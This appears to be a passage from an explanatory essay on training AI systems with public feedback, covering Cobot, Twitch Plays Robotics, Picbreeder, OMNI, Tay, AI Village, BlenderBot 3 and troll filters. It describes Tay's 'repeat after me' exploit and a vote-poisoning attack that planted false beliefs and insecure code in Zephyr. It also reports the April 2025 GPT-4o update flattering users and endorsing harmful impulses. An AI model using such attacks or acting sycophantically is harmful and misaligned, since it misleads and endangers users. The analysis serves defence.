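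The MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, recommends that an agent show people what it intends to do, for example by looking at the object it is about to use, so that its teacher can correct a mistake before it happens. Cobot gave its users no such warning before it made a remark.

### A small, friendly test

Isbell and colleagues called their results "preliminary but compelling" in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2001). Cobot learned different behaviour for different people from scarce, messy feedback while they were using LambdaMOO for their own purposes. The evidence that it matched strong preferences is good for Users M and S but much weaker for everyone else.

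The experiment had no second version of Cobot with a pooled reward, so it can't show how much the separate policies helped. Nobody measured whether the other people in the room enjoyed themselves more when User M's share of the vote was smaller. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues write in *Cobot*, another paper on the experiment, that experiments in LambdaMOO are "virtually impossible to replicate" because its users are scattered around the world and form a community of their own. They also describe these users as generally curious and good with technology, which probably made them more patient teachers than most.

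At worst, Cobot's nine actions could bore or annoy people, and training could not add new ones. An equal vote is also easier to accept when it only decides things like roll calls. Such a vote does not account for how much an action matters to each person, or for whether some requests should be off limits however many people make them. Those questions are harder to avoid when the public votes on an AI system's principles.

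Even with voting, some users complained that Cobot filled the room with spam, partly because people kept asking it for statistics out loud. The team let certain regulars order Cobot to ignore individual users. They also added a "silence" command that let a single user stop it from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time, whatever the rest of the room wanted.

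## Robots evolved by a Twitch audience that also chose the commands

Viewers of Twitch Plays Robotics, a live stream, judged simulated robots and also made up the commands the robots were meant to obey. This gave them more power than people in LambdaMOO, who could train Cobot to favour some of its nine actions but couldn't add new ones. A group at the University of Vermont ran the stream on Twitch, a site where people mostly watch others play video games and talk in a chat window beside the video. It ran three times, in 2015, 2017 and 2019–20. *Crowd grounding*, by Matthews and Bongard, describes the last and longest run.

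Grounding a word means connecting it to something outside language, such as a way of moving. An engineer could write a reward function for "move forward", but not for "be interesting". Demonstrations don't always help either, because a person can't easily show a round robot how to roll. Matthews and Bongard let the crowd both choose the words and judge the robots' responses.

### Ten robots and a chat window

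Each robot had a body of jointed cylinders and a small neural network that controlled its motors. The robots changed through an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, deletes the worse ones and replaces them with randomly altered copies, or mutants, of the better ones. Normally a formula decides which candidates are better. This is the fitness function, and it does much the same job as a reward function. Here nobody wrote one, and the viewers did the selecting:

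- Every 30 seconds, the system picked two of its ten robots at random, gave both the same command and showed them side by side.
- Viewers typed the first letter of the colour of the more obedient robot.
- The system added an approval to that robot's record and a rejection to the other's.
- If one robot had more approvals and fewer rejections than another, the system deleted the other. (The inequality printed in *Crowd grounding* has this backwards, which must be a slip.)
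- Half the time a mutant of the better robot took the empty place, and half the time a completely random robot did.

Suppose red and blue are both new robots, and a single viewer types "r". Red then has one approval and no rejections, while blue has no approvals and one rejection, so the system deletes blue immediately. If blue had instead lost to an older robot with 20 approvals and 5 rejections, the system would not have deleted it, because the older robot had more rejections than blue. The rule compares totals, not rates, so a robot's survival depended a good deal on which robot it was compared with first.

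The totals also combined all commands, so a robot that won at "rolling" got the same credit as one that won at "jumping". It could then lose its place because viewers next asked for clapping.

### What one persistent viewer can do

The researchers started the list with two commands, "moving" and "being interesting". Viewers could add anything they liked by typing it after an asterisk, provided the system's dictionary contained every word. For each pair of robots, the system drew a command at random, with probability

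P(command) = number of times people had typed it / number of times people had typed any command

Suppose viewers have typed 100 commands so far, and then someone types "math" 100 times because they find it funny to ask robots for it.

| Command | Times typed before | Chance before | Times typed after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walking | 40 | 40% | 40 | 20% |
| jumping | 30 | 30% | 30 | 15% |
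| rolling | 20 | 20% | 20 | 10% |
| math | 10 | 10% | 110 | 55% |

More than half the trials now use the command "math". The formula counts messages rather than people, and old messages never expire, so the effect continues after this viewer leaves. The other viewers would have to type 900 commands of their own to bring "math" back down to 10% of trials. Cobot's most active trainer, by contrast, had one vote among the people present and lost it on leaving the room.

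*Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017) describes a different rule for the 2017 run. Every three minutes, the command that viewers had typed most often won. A viewer alone in the chat could choose every command, but two others who agreed on a different one could outvote that viewer if all three typed at the same rate. A minority would rarely get its command under this rule, whereas the 2019 lottery gave every proposal some chance.

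The 2017 stream also displayed a score for each command, to show viewers what the robots might be able to learn. It compared the second half of the time a command had been in use with the first:

C = (yes₂ − no₂) − (yes₁ − no₁)

If "jump" got 10 yeses and 30 noes in the first half, then 25 yeses and 15 noes in the second, its score is 10 − (−20) = 30. A command that every robot already obeys scores low. Twitch Plays Robotics' *FAQs* give the example of "be a robot", which would always earn a yes. The score gave the crowd a rough measure of which tasks were worth practising, but nobody had to follow it.

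### Two million trials, few of them judged

Over nine months, 1,058 people typed in the chat, and 827 of them judged at least one robot. The stream ran day and night, but most of the time nobody was watching. Viewers judged about 1.2% of the more than two million robot evaluations it showed. Anetsberger and Bongard report in *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* that they ended the earlier run, in 2015, after 22 days because hardly anyone was still visiting.

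Participants in the 2019–20 run gave a median of six judgements each and an average of 38, which implies about 31,000 in total. One viewer gave 3,963, roughly an eighth of the total. Viewers proposed 641 commands, including "math", but the most popular were all movements: walking, jumping, running, clapping and rolling.

Robots from older lines tended to get only slightly more approval from viewers. Matthews and Bongard measured a robot's age as the number of generations since a random robot founded its line, and its approval on a scale from −1, if viewers always preferred the other robot, to 1. The correlation between the two was 0.126, which they call very weak. It is statistically significant, but with over 8,000 robots a correlation of 0.03 would have been too. Age accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the robots' approval ranks.

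Almost 60% of first-generation robots received only rejections before they were replaced, compared with about 40% of those from the third generation onwards. This is some evidence that selection by the crowd beat random search. It doesn't show how obedient the robots became, because every judgement added one approval and one rejection, so approval measures only whether a robot beat its rivals, many of which were random newcomers.

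The viewers' answers were probably not the main problem. After the 2017 run, Mahoor and colleagues trained networks to predict viewers' reactions to "move" and "stop" from recordings of the robots' movements. For seven of the eight kinds of robot they tested, the networks predicted the real reactions better than randomly shuffled ones, so viewers weren't just typing letters at random. Viewers did sometimes disagree about what a command meant. When a blue robot tried to "run", one viewer voted yes and explained, "thats how i run", while another voted no because the robot was only walking.

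The more likely problem is that the crowd issued too many different commands. Its 31,000 judgements averaged fewer than 50 for each of the 641 commands, while Hopper's backflip alone took about 900 comparisons. Both papers also cite catastrophic forgetting as a cause, in which learning one task overwrites what a system had learned about another. In 2017, a population might have evolved to obey one command and then been wiped out by the next. In the later run, most of the robots with enough data to check were good at only a few commands.

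### Do similar words produce similar movements?

The title *Crowd grounding* refers to a more ambitious claim. It would be useful if a robot that had learned "jump" also responded roughly correctly when somebody typed "hop". In 2017 this could hardly happen, because the system represented each command by one random number, so "jump" was no more likely to be close to "hop" than to "stop".

The later robots used word2vec, a network from Google that turns each word into a list of 300 numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Before each trial, the system fed the command's list into the robot's network one number at a time. The activity left in five hidden neurons then affected how the robot moved. Five neurons can't hold much of a 300-number list, but evolution could in principle favour robots that kept the useful part.

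Matthews and Bongard tested whether similar words produced similar behaviour. They measured how similar two words were by the distance between their lists, which is 0.13 for "swim" and "swimming" and 1.12 for "crouching" and "launch". They used the crowd's verdicts to measure similarity in behaviour. If a red robot beats a blue one at "dance" and the same red robot also beats the same blue one at "dancing", the two commands count as behaviourally close. They count as distant if the winner changes.

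The two distances showed almost no correlation (0.002) across all pairs of commands. Most pairs had very little data, so the researchers repeated the analysis with increasingly high minimum numbers of judgements. Correlations were significant over a wide range of minimums above 12, and the strongest was 0.247, at a minimum of 34. The researchers also analysed the six largest families of robots separately and found significant alignment in only one.

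They conclude that robots were better aligned under popular commands, and suggest that the crowd may have preferred aligned robots or chosen commands that encouraged alignment. They acknowledge that noisy data on the less popular commands could also explain the pattern. The correlation of 0.247 is the best of many they tried, though they corrected the significance test for this.

A more basic problem with the measure is that viewers know what the words mean, which could produce the correlation by itself. Suppose the red robot hops and the blue robot rolls, whatever anybody types. Viewers will prefer red for "jumping" and "hopping", and blue for "rolling". The method would then find that similar commands produce similar behaviour, although neither robot responds to commands. Repeating the experiment with random numbers in place of the word2vec lists would separate the two explanations. The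 current evidence that these robots carried over what they had learned from one word to a similar one is weak.

### Breeding pictures with no goal

Selecting by eye predates Twitch. In his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program in which a person evolves drawings by repeatedly choosing one to have offspring. Researchers call this interactive evolution, and its best-known large experiment is Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008 and ran for about eight years. As *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes, the site showed visitors 15 pictures at a time, and they clicked on the ones they liked. The next set contained mutated offspring of those pictures. When visitors were happy with a picture, they published it.

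The main obstacle is fatigue. Secretan and colleagues cite a review by Takagi, who found that people usually give up after 10 to 20 generations, often before anything remarkable appears. Earlier systems tried to share the work by letting a crowd vote on what should survive, but people's preferences conflict, so the result tends to be a mediocre compromise.

Picbreeder's solution was to let any visitor branch from a published picture, evolving it in a new direction without changing the original. Someone who saw a face in a blob could evolve it into a face, while another user turned the same blob into a teapot. By 2011 users had published over 7,000 pictures after more than 140,000 generations of selection. That is about 20 generations per picture, roughly where Takagi's users gave up, but Picbreeder's users could start where others had stopped.

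Twitch viewers couldn't each follow their own branch. All their judgements went into the same ten robots, so viewers who wanted a good jumper competed for places with viewers who wanted a good roller. Branching would have suited a collection of simulated robots too, but it helps less with a product that has to behave the same way for everybody.

Participation in Picbreeder was also uneven. Secretan and colleagues counted almost 90,000 visits but reported that most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley later gave totals of just over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 pictures.

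The site became famous among researchers for how its best pictures came about. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding variations on an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had slid down and now looked like the wheels of a car. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) retells the story. Such sudden changes are possible because a small neural network generates each picture by computing the brightness of every point from its position. Altering one connection can move or reshape everything at once while keeping the picture symmetrical.

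A picture of a skull on Picbreeder has a similar history. Its ancestors over 74 generations looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and people chose each because they liked it, not because they were hoping for a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, set six Picbreeder images as targets for the same software and had a program select whatever most resembled the target. This produced much larger networks than necessary for the simpler images and never reproduced the more complex ones. A program that rewards resemblance to a skull discards the doughnut because the two don't look much alike.

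This is good evidence that a sensible-looking objective can block the route to its own target. But it doesn't show that a crowd without goals is a good way to get a particular result. Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from images that people had already found, and they note that Picbreeder's users also fail when they set out to evolve a butterfly or a flower. The users found thousands of interesting pictures, but nobody could have picked one in advance and had the crowd produce it. Conventional training can also reach such targets. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares Picbreeder's skull with a copy drawn by a conventionally trained network, and finds that Picbreeder's network is better organised internally.

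The car led Stanley to novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that selects whatever differs most from what came before. The Vermont group borrowed from it in 2017, when they found that the robots viewers selected weren't producing enough interesting behaviour. They evolved a second population out of sight, using a formula that favoured robots whose path changed most when the command changed. Every hour they added one of these, coloured silver, to the robots on screen.

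### A language model decides what is interesting

An agent can satisfy a formula for novelty with endless trivial differences. For example, a household robot could keep moving the cutlery to slightly new positions. People quickly notice that this is pointless, but they tire, log off, or type unhelpful commands such as "math". *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to judge what is interesting. The paper argues that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on that writing has already learned something about the difference.

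OMNI uses two steps to choose which tasks an agent should practise. First it estimates learning progress by comparing the agent's recent success rate on each task with a slower-moving average. Tasks that are far too hard or already mastered show no change and get little practice. This is similar to the scores on the 2017 Twitch stream, but OMNI also counts a falling success rate as much as a rising one, so the agent goes back to tasks it is starting to forget.

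Then the language model receives a list of the tasks the agent does well and predicts which of the others people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the practice time of the boring ones by 0.001 and rescales the total. One test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, with 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting and 90 boring variations such as "collect 7 wood". If the agent were making equal progress on all 105, allocating practice by learning progress alone would give the interesting tasks 14% of the time. The multiplier raises their share to over 99%.

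The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned across ten runs. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen where the language model GPT-4 also proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checked them.

| Test | Random tasks | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
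| AI2-THOR, unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

These are large gains, but they depend on a fairly undemanding notion of what is interesting. In Crafter, the researchers decided what was boring, which mostly meant repetition. GPT-3 was given examples and only had to recognise that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting one. In the kitchen, the alternatives to GPT-4's suggestions were random combinations, such as breaking an egg and then putting a potato in the sink while the bread was sliced. An agent will learn more from "pick up the knife" than from these combinations, whether or not anyone finds that task interesting.

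In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model does almost everything the Twitch audience did, and more. The model proposes a task, then writes the program for the simulated world, the reward function and a separate test of success. In a second query, it compares the task with similar ones in an archive and rejects the task if it is dull. An agent then trains on the task, starting from the policy it learned for the most similar one.

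In one run, a simulated robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system rejected one as uninteresting. The tasks came in a sensible order. After the robot had crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model generated a bridge with both. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

People only checked the results. Fifty participants agreed with the automatic success test 72.7% of the time, which is far from reliable for a yes-or-no question. Faldor and colleagues also report that the system kept producing new and interesting tasks for as long as they could afford to run it. But a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting, so that measurement doesn't show whether people would have agreed.

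### Picbreeder without people

Replacing the crowd in this way assumes that what people write online captures what they would choose when they see something for the first time, and that one model can stand in for many people. OMNI uses a model of what humans would typically find interesting, whereas in Picbreeder an image of a doughnut survived if one person liked it.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, tested the substitution by rebuilding Picbreeder and having Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can process images, make the choices. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers compared the published pictures with those of the original human users. They measured how well the pictures matched a list of 1,824 everyday objects, how varied they looked, and how varied their subjects were, based on written captions. Higher is better in each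 column.

| Who chose the pictures | Match to everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

On its own, the model produced recognisable things but hardly more variety than random clicking. It kept returning to the same subjects, and some collections filled up with near-identical foxes and fishbones. It also took smaller steps to reach a car, going from a bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car, whereas people had gone from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse and fixated more on perfecting one thing.

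Earle and colleagues then tried to imitate a crowd by giving each session one of up to 1,000 invented personalities. With ten, each personality mostly kept to its own kind of picture, and one looking for the colour of terracotta published a series of almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000, a personality rarely found its own earlier work among the pictures on offer and had to start from another's. Overall variety rose nearly to the human level, and the variety of subjects slightly exceeded it.

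The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these collections were dense, mostly grey patterns that don't depict anything, yet these scored highest for variety of subject, which was measured from captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect that the patterns work like adversarial images, which exploit a network's errors so that it detects things no person would see.

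Zhang and colleagues had expected something like this. They warn that any model of interestingness, like a reward model, will break down once a system optimises against it, and they propose that people keep correcting it with new judgements. The language model would still make the thousands of routine choices that wore out Picbreeder's visitors, and people would check samples of its decisions.

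## Agents exposed to hostile users: Tay, BlenderBot 3 and poisoned feedback

The Twitch viewers who asked robots to do "math" wasted some of the robots' time, but they didn't mean any harm. A public chatbot is likely to attract more hostile users, because some people enjoy making one say something vile. How far the damage spreads depends on whether their messages change a single reply, an agent's stored notes, or the model that everybody else uses.

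### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot meant to sound like a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Users soon got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published an apology two days after the launch, as Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test on 30 March, and it tweeted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again.

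Some of this required no learning. If a user tweeted "repeat after me" and then a message, Tay posted the message, as The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) describes. Tay could have done this for its first user, whatever the message said. Lee admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay began by parroting people and later produced offensive tweets of its own. Those tweets could have come from the public data Microsoft trained it on, or from the conversation Tay was having at the time, which would have had no lasting effect on it. They could also have come from records of earlier conversations with the same user, since Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would keep such records to tailor its replies to each person. Or Microsoft's system may have been updating a shared model from users' tweets,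 in which case the trolls changed Tay for everyone.

No public technical account settles which of these happened. The evidence is thin for the story people still tell, that Tay learned "a little too much, too fast", as IBTimes UK joked. Better evidence would be a record showing that Tay insulted strangers who hadn't provoked it, and did so more often after the trolls arrived.

### Steering agents without training them

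A more recent project, AI Village, shows how much the public can influence agents without training them. The nonprofit Sage has run it since April 2025. Several language-model agents each get a computer and pursue a common goal while people watch online. Until August 2025, any viewer could post in the agents' group chat.

The agents' first goal was to raise money for charity over 30 days. In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky describes how viewers got one agent to make a video game, another to watch cat videos and a third to teach maths in Spanish. Someone wanted a four-day itinerary for Warsaw. One agent briefly looked into the connection between effective altruism (EA), a charity movement, and the games company EA Sports. Viewers also inspired an attempt at an OnlyFans page, and the organisers introduced chat moderation earlier than planned.

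None of this trained the models. According to AI Village's FAQ, the agents run on the same models as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Before each action, the model receives a text containing its instructions, the agent's own notes and recent events, including chat messages. A viewer's request affects what the agent does next because it becomes part of that text. About every 40 actions, the system prompts the agent to add to its notes, which carry over from one goal to the next. A request that got into the notes could therefore influence that agent for weeks, but it would not affect a second agent using the same model with empty notes.

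The organisers later closed the chat to viewers, partly because of trolling. The early agents had needed viewers' help because they were so bad at using computers. One had drafted a thank-you email to donors and kept trying to send it to an address it had made up, until a person pointed this out. Once stronger models could manage without help, the organisers also wanted to be sure that the agents' plans came from the agents themselves.

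Closing the chat also appears to have hurt fundraising. The first agents raised $1,984, while a later and more capable group raised $510. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the drop mainly to lower viewer interest, partly because viewers could no longer join in. The novelty had also worn off, so the difference can't be attributed to the chat alone.

### BlenderBot 3 and its public

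Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, open to adults in the United States, to collect conversations and train later versions on them. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *BlenderBot 3* that training happens in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". So a troll could not change the chatbot for other people overnight, and the researchers had time to look at the conversations.

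A separate classifier checked every user message and every reply, and the chatbot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Users could give a reply a thumbs up, or a thumbs down with a reason such as "off topic" or "rude". To check this feedback, Shuster and colleagues showed some of the same replies to paid raters, who agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. The figure for likes probably understates how reliable they were, because a reply counted as disliked if one of three raters disliked it. If each rater independently rejected a good reply 10% of the time, at least one of the three would reject it 27% of the time.

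The users' own messages were worse. The raters judged 31% of them bad, and 42% of the bad ones rude or inappropriate, which is about one in eight of all user messages.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of the conversations met this threshold. The test is crude, as they acknowledge, since one flagged message was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages.

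They then checked whether hostile users also gave dishonest feedback. The table shows how often paid raters called a reply good, depending on what the user had done with it.

| User's reaction to the reply | Rated good, standard conversations | Rated good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No reaction | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Marked inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
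| Marked off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Likes are a little less informative in the adversarial conversations, but the feedback there still separates good replies from bad ones fairly well. Someone who swears at a chatbot may still give a sincere thumbs down when it talks nonsense. Throwing out everything from hostile conversations would have wasted a lot of useful data.

How hostile people are also depends on the setting. The few users Meta recruited through a small advertising campaign before launching BlenderBot 3 were much less adversarial. After the press coverage, many conversations turned to divisive politics, or to Facebook and its chief executive. In LIGHT, an earlier text game where players earned points for acting a character well, most people behaved. Friendlier users may also have misled Microsoft, which had run another chatbot, Xiaoice, before Tay. Fortune says Xiaoice was talking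 to 15 million people in China.

### Telling helpers from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for ways to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. They didn't retrain BlenderBot 3 itself. Their test used a small classifier that learns from users' labels whether a message is safe or unsafe. The researchers took messages whose correct labels they knew, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and made half of the users trolls of one kind:

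- Standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls did the same, but with messages chosen to be hard to classify.
- Lazy trolls labelled at random 80% of the time.
- Safe trolls called everything safe, and unsafe trolls called everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls supplied only subtle abuse and labelled all of it safe.

To find bad labels, the system splits the data into groups, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the group left out. It repeats this for every group. A label that differs from the prediction is suspicious. Example-level filtering removes only the suspicious labels, while user-level filtering removes everything from a person who has too many of them. The system can also do both, dropping the worst users entirely and then removing suspicious labels from the rest.

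This can work even when half the users are trolls. If the trolls get 80% of their labels wrong, 40% of all labels are wrong. Most labels are still correct, so the classifier tends to learn the right answer.

The table shows the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled messages after training on the remaining data. The last column shows what the error rate would be if exactly the right data were removed.

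| Trolls among the users | No filter | Suspicious labels removed | Suspicious users removed | Both | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

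Looking at a person's whole record helps, but removing all of a person's labels is usually worse than removing single labels, because most of these trolls are right some of the time. A gentler method scores each label by combining the plausibility the classifier assigns to it with the average plausibility of the same person's other labels. Suppose the two count equally and the cut-off is 0.4. If Ana gives a label with a plausibility of 0.2 but her others average 0.9, the score is 0.55 and her label stays. The same label from a troll whose others average 0.3 scores 0.25, and the system removes it. This method reduced the error with standard trolls to 15% and did no harm when there were no trolls.

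Every filter failed against gaslight trolls. The classifier has no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse to learn from, so it tends to label the abuse harmless, as the trolls do. Example-level filtering caught only 12% of the false labels. Removing suspicious users caught 63% and, by the paper's count, removed nothing else, yet the error rate still rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the lopsided data is part of the problem but don't fully explain the result. They think real users could behave like these trolls.

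The training sets contained only 200 messages, from about 20 simulated users, so the exact percentages won't apply to a large chatbot. Ju and colleagues also tried to find bad messages in 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations, and again did better when they considered the sender's other messages.

### What Meta's chatbot learned from the public

Xu and colleagues used one of these filters on the real feedback when they trained the next version, BlenderBot 3x. They first trained a reward model on 94,428 likes and dislikes from users. It predicted whether a reply was good with 80.7% accuracy, and removing suspicious users raised this only to 82.0%. The gain was probably small because real users were much more reliable than a crowd in which half the members lie 80% of the time.

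Paid raters helped much more. A reward model trained on their 22,928 judgements, about a quarter as many, reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered public feedback brought it to 89.2%. But paid raters had also supplied the answers for the test, which gave their judgements an advantage.

The researchers compared several ways of using the conversations to train a small version of the chatbot. Training it to imitate the users' messages lowered the share of its replies that the reward model classified as good from 83% to 79%. Results were better when they used the reward model to label the chatbot's own past replies, then trained the chatbot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. They applied this method to the full-sized model three times, discarding good examples from people who had posted unsafe messages. Paid raters then approved of 94.4% of its replies, up from 85.3%.

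That test used only harmless conversations. In the most hostile ones, training on general approval lowered the small model's share of safe replies from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model had too many other things to measure, and that some of the replies it scored highly were unsafe. They fixed this by adding examples in which the chatbot declines to discuss a sensitive subject, and others that discourage it from declining in a harmless conversation. The share of safe replies rose above 99%, as judged by a classifier. The public's conversations improved the model a good deal, but the improvement also required paid raters and separate safety training.

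### A few hundred votes from one user

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues studied an attacker more deliberate than most trolls. Like any other user, she can only type prompts and vote on the replies. She can't edit the training data or write the model's answers. The researchers simulated her votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, on the result.

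In one test, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an animal that doesn't exist. It chose the false one 5% of the time before training. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

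The attack also worked with false financial news. The model already picked the false headline 34% of the time, and the attack raised this to about 81%. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%. Hillel and colleagues think the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, because ordinary feedback is mostly about other topics and so doesn't contradict the false claim. A large crowd therefore corrects an error only if enough of its members give feedback on the same question.

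These multiple-choice results make the attack look stronger than it would be in conversation. When asked open questions, the model mostly reverted to the true answer. Even with half of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. The model could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it more frequent.

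The effect also depended on the training method. The paper reports effects of only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers for a method that learns from pairs of answers instead of single votes. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the main results, which seems to overstate the similarity.

Nobody knows how well this would work on a commercial chatbot, where companies may already filter feedback. A hundred votes would be about 0.1% of the reactions Meta collected for BlenderBot 3, and Hillel and colleagues report success only with shares of about 1% or more. They call for better auditing and cleaning of feedback but don't test a defence. A company could limit the weight of each account's votes, look for bursts of votes on the same odd claim, and compare each new model with the previous one on specific facts and on code security before releasing it. It could also score users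 as Ju and colleagues did, since all the poisoned votes come from one person.

### Honest people who look like trolls

All these filters also remove honest feedback. The combined filter worked best against standard trolls, but only 54% of the labels it removed were bad. In a set of 200 labels with 80 false ones, it would remove about 66 of the false labels and about 57 of the 120 correct ones. This assumes that the paper counts only wrong labels as troll data. If it counts everything the trolls submitted, the loss of honest data is greater. The classifier still improved, because the task was simple enough that removing most of the false labels helped more than losing nearly half of the correct ones hurt.

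That is tolerable if the lost labels are a random sample, but they may well come from the same people repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 users label messages, and 50 of them belong to a group that a certain slang word insults. Those 50 mark messages containing the word as unsafe, while the other 950 see nothing wrong with it. A classifier trained on everyone's labels will predict "safe", so the 50 will appear mistaken. Suppose one of them labels ten messages, four of which contain the word. If the filter drops anyone with more than 30% suspicious labels, it discards all ten of her labels, including the six nobody disputes.

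The developer might even mistake this for an improvement, because without the 50 people the model agrees better with the remaining users and will score higher on a test set labelled by majority vote. Ju and colleagues couldn't have detected the problem, because every message in their benchmark has one label that counts as correct. The same problem arises when estimating the reliability of well-meaning trainers.

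User-level filtering seems especially likely to exclude people with unusual but sincere views. It works because trolls misbehave repeatedly, but these people are consistent too, and it is hard to see how any filter could tell the two groups apart from their votes alone. Someone would have to look at what the filter removed or ask people for their reasons. Ju and colleagues mention that Wikipedia's editors deal with vandals themselves and that helpful users might do the same for a chatbot, but they didn't try it.

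Limiting the votes from each account is fairer to minorities, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone agrees with them. With a limit of 20, an attacker who cast 200 votes would lose nine-tenths of her influence, while most honest users would lose none. The limit offers less protection against a group, because ten people could cast the same 200 votes while each staying within it. Microsoft blamed Tay's behaviour on "a coordinated effort by some users".

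## Popularity as a training signal: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot can behave badly even without trolls if its developers train it on what ordinary users like. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering people and endorsing their bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

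OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. In it, OpenAI admits that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and got ChatGPT to write affirmations that celebrated hunger.

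### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The April 2025 update was fairly routine. OpenAI had already made five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each one, it tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in a single model. It trained that model on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

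Before the release, OpenAI had evidence from several kinds of test:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, personality and other areas, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that agreed too readily with a well-meaning one.
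- A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. They seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI had to weigh a few people's unease against the good numbers. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

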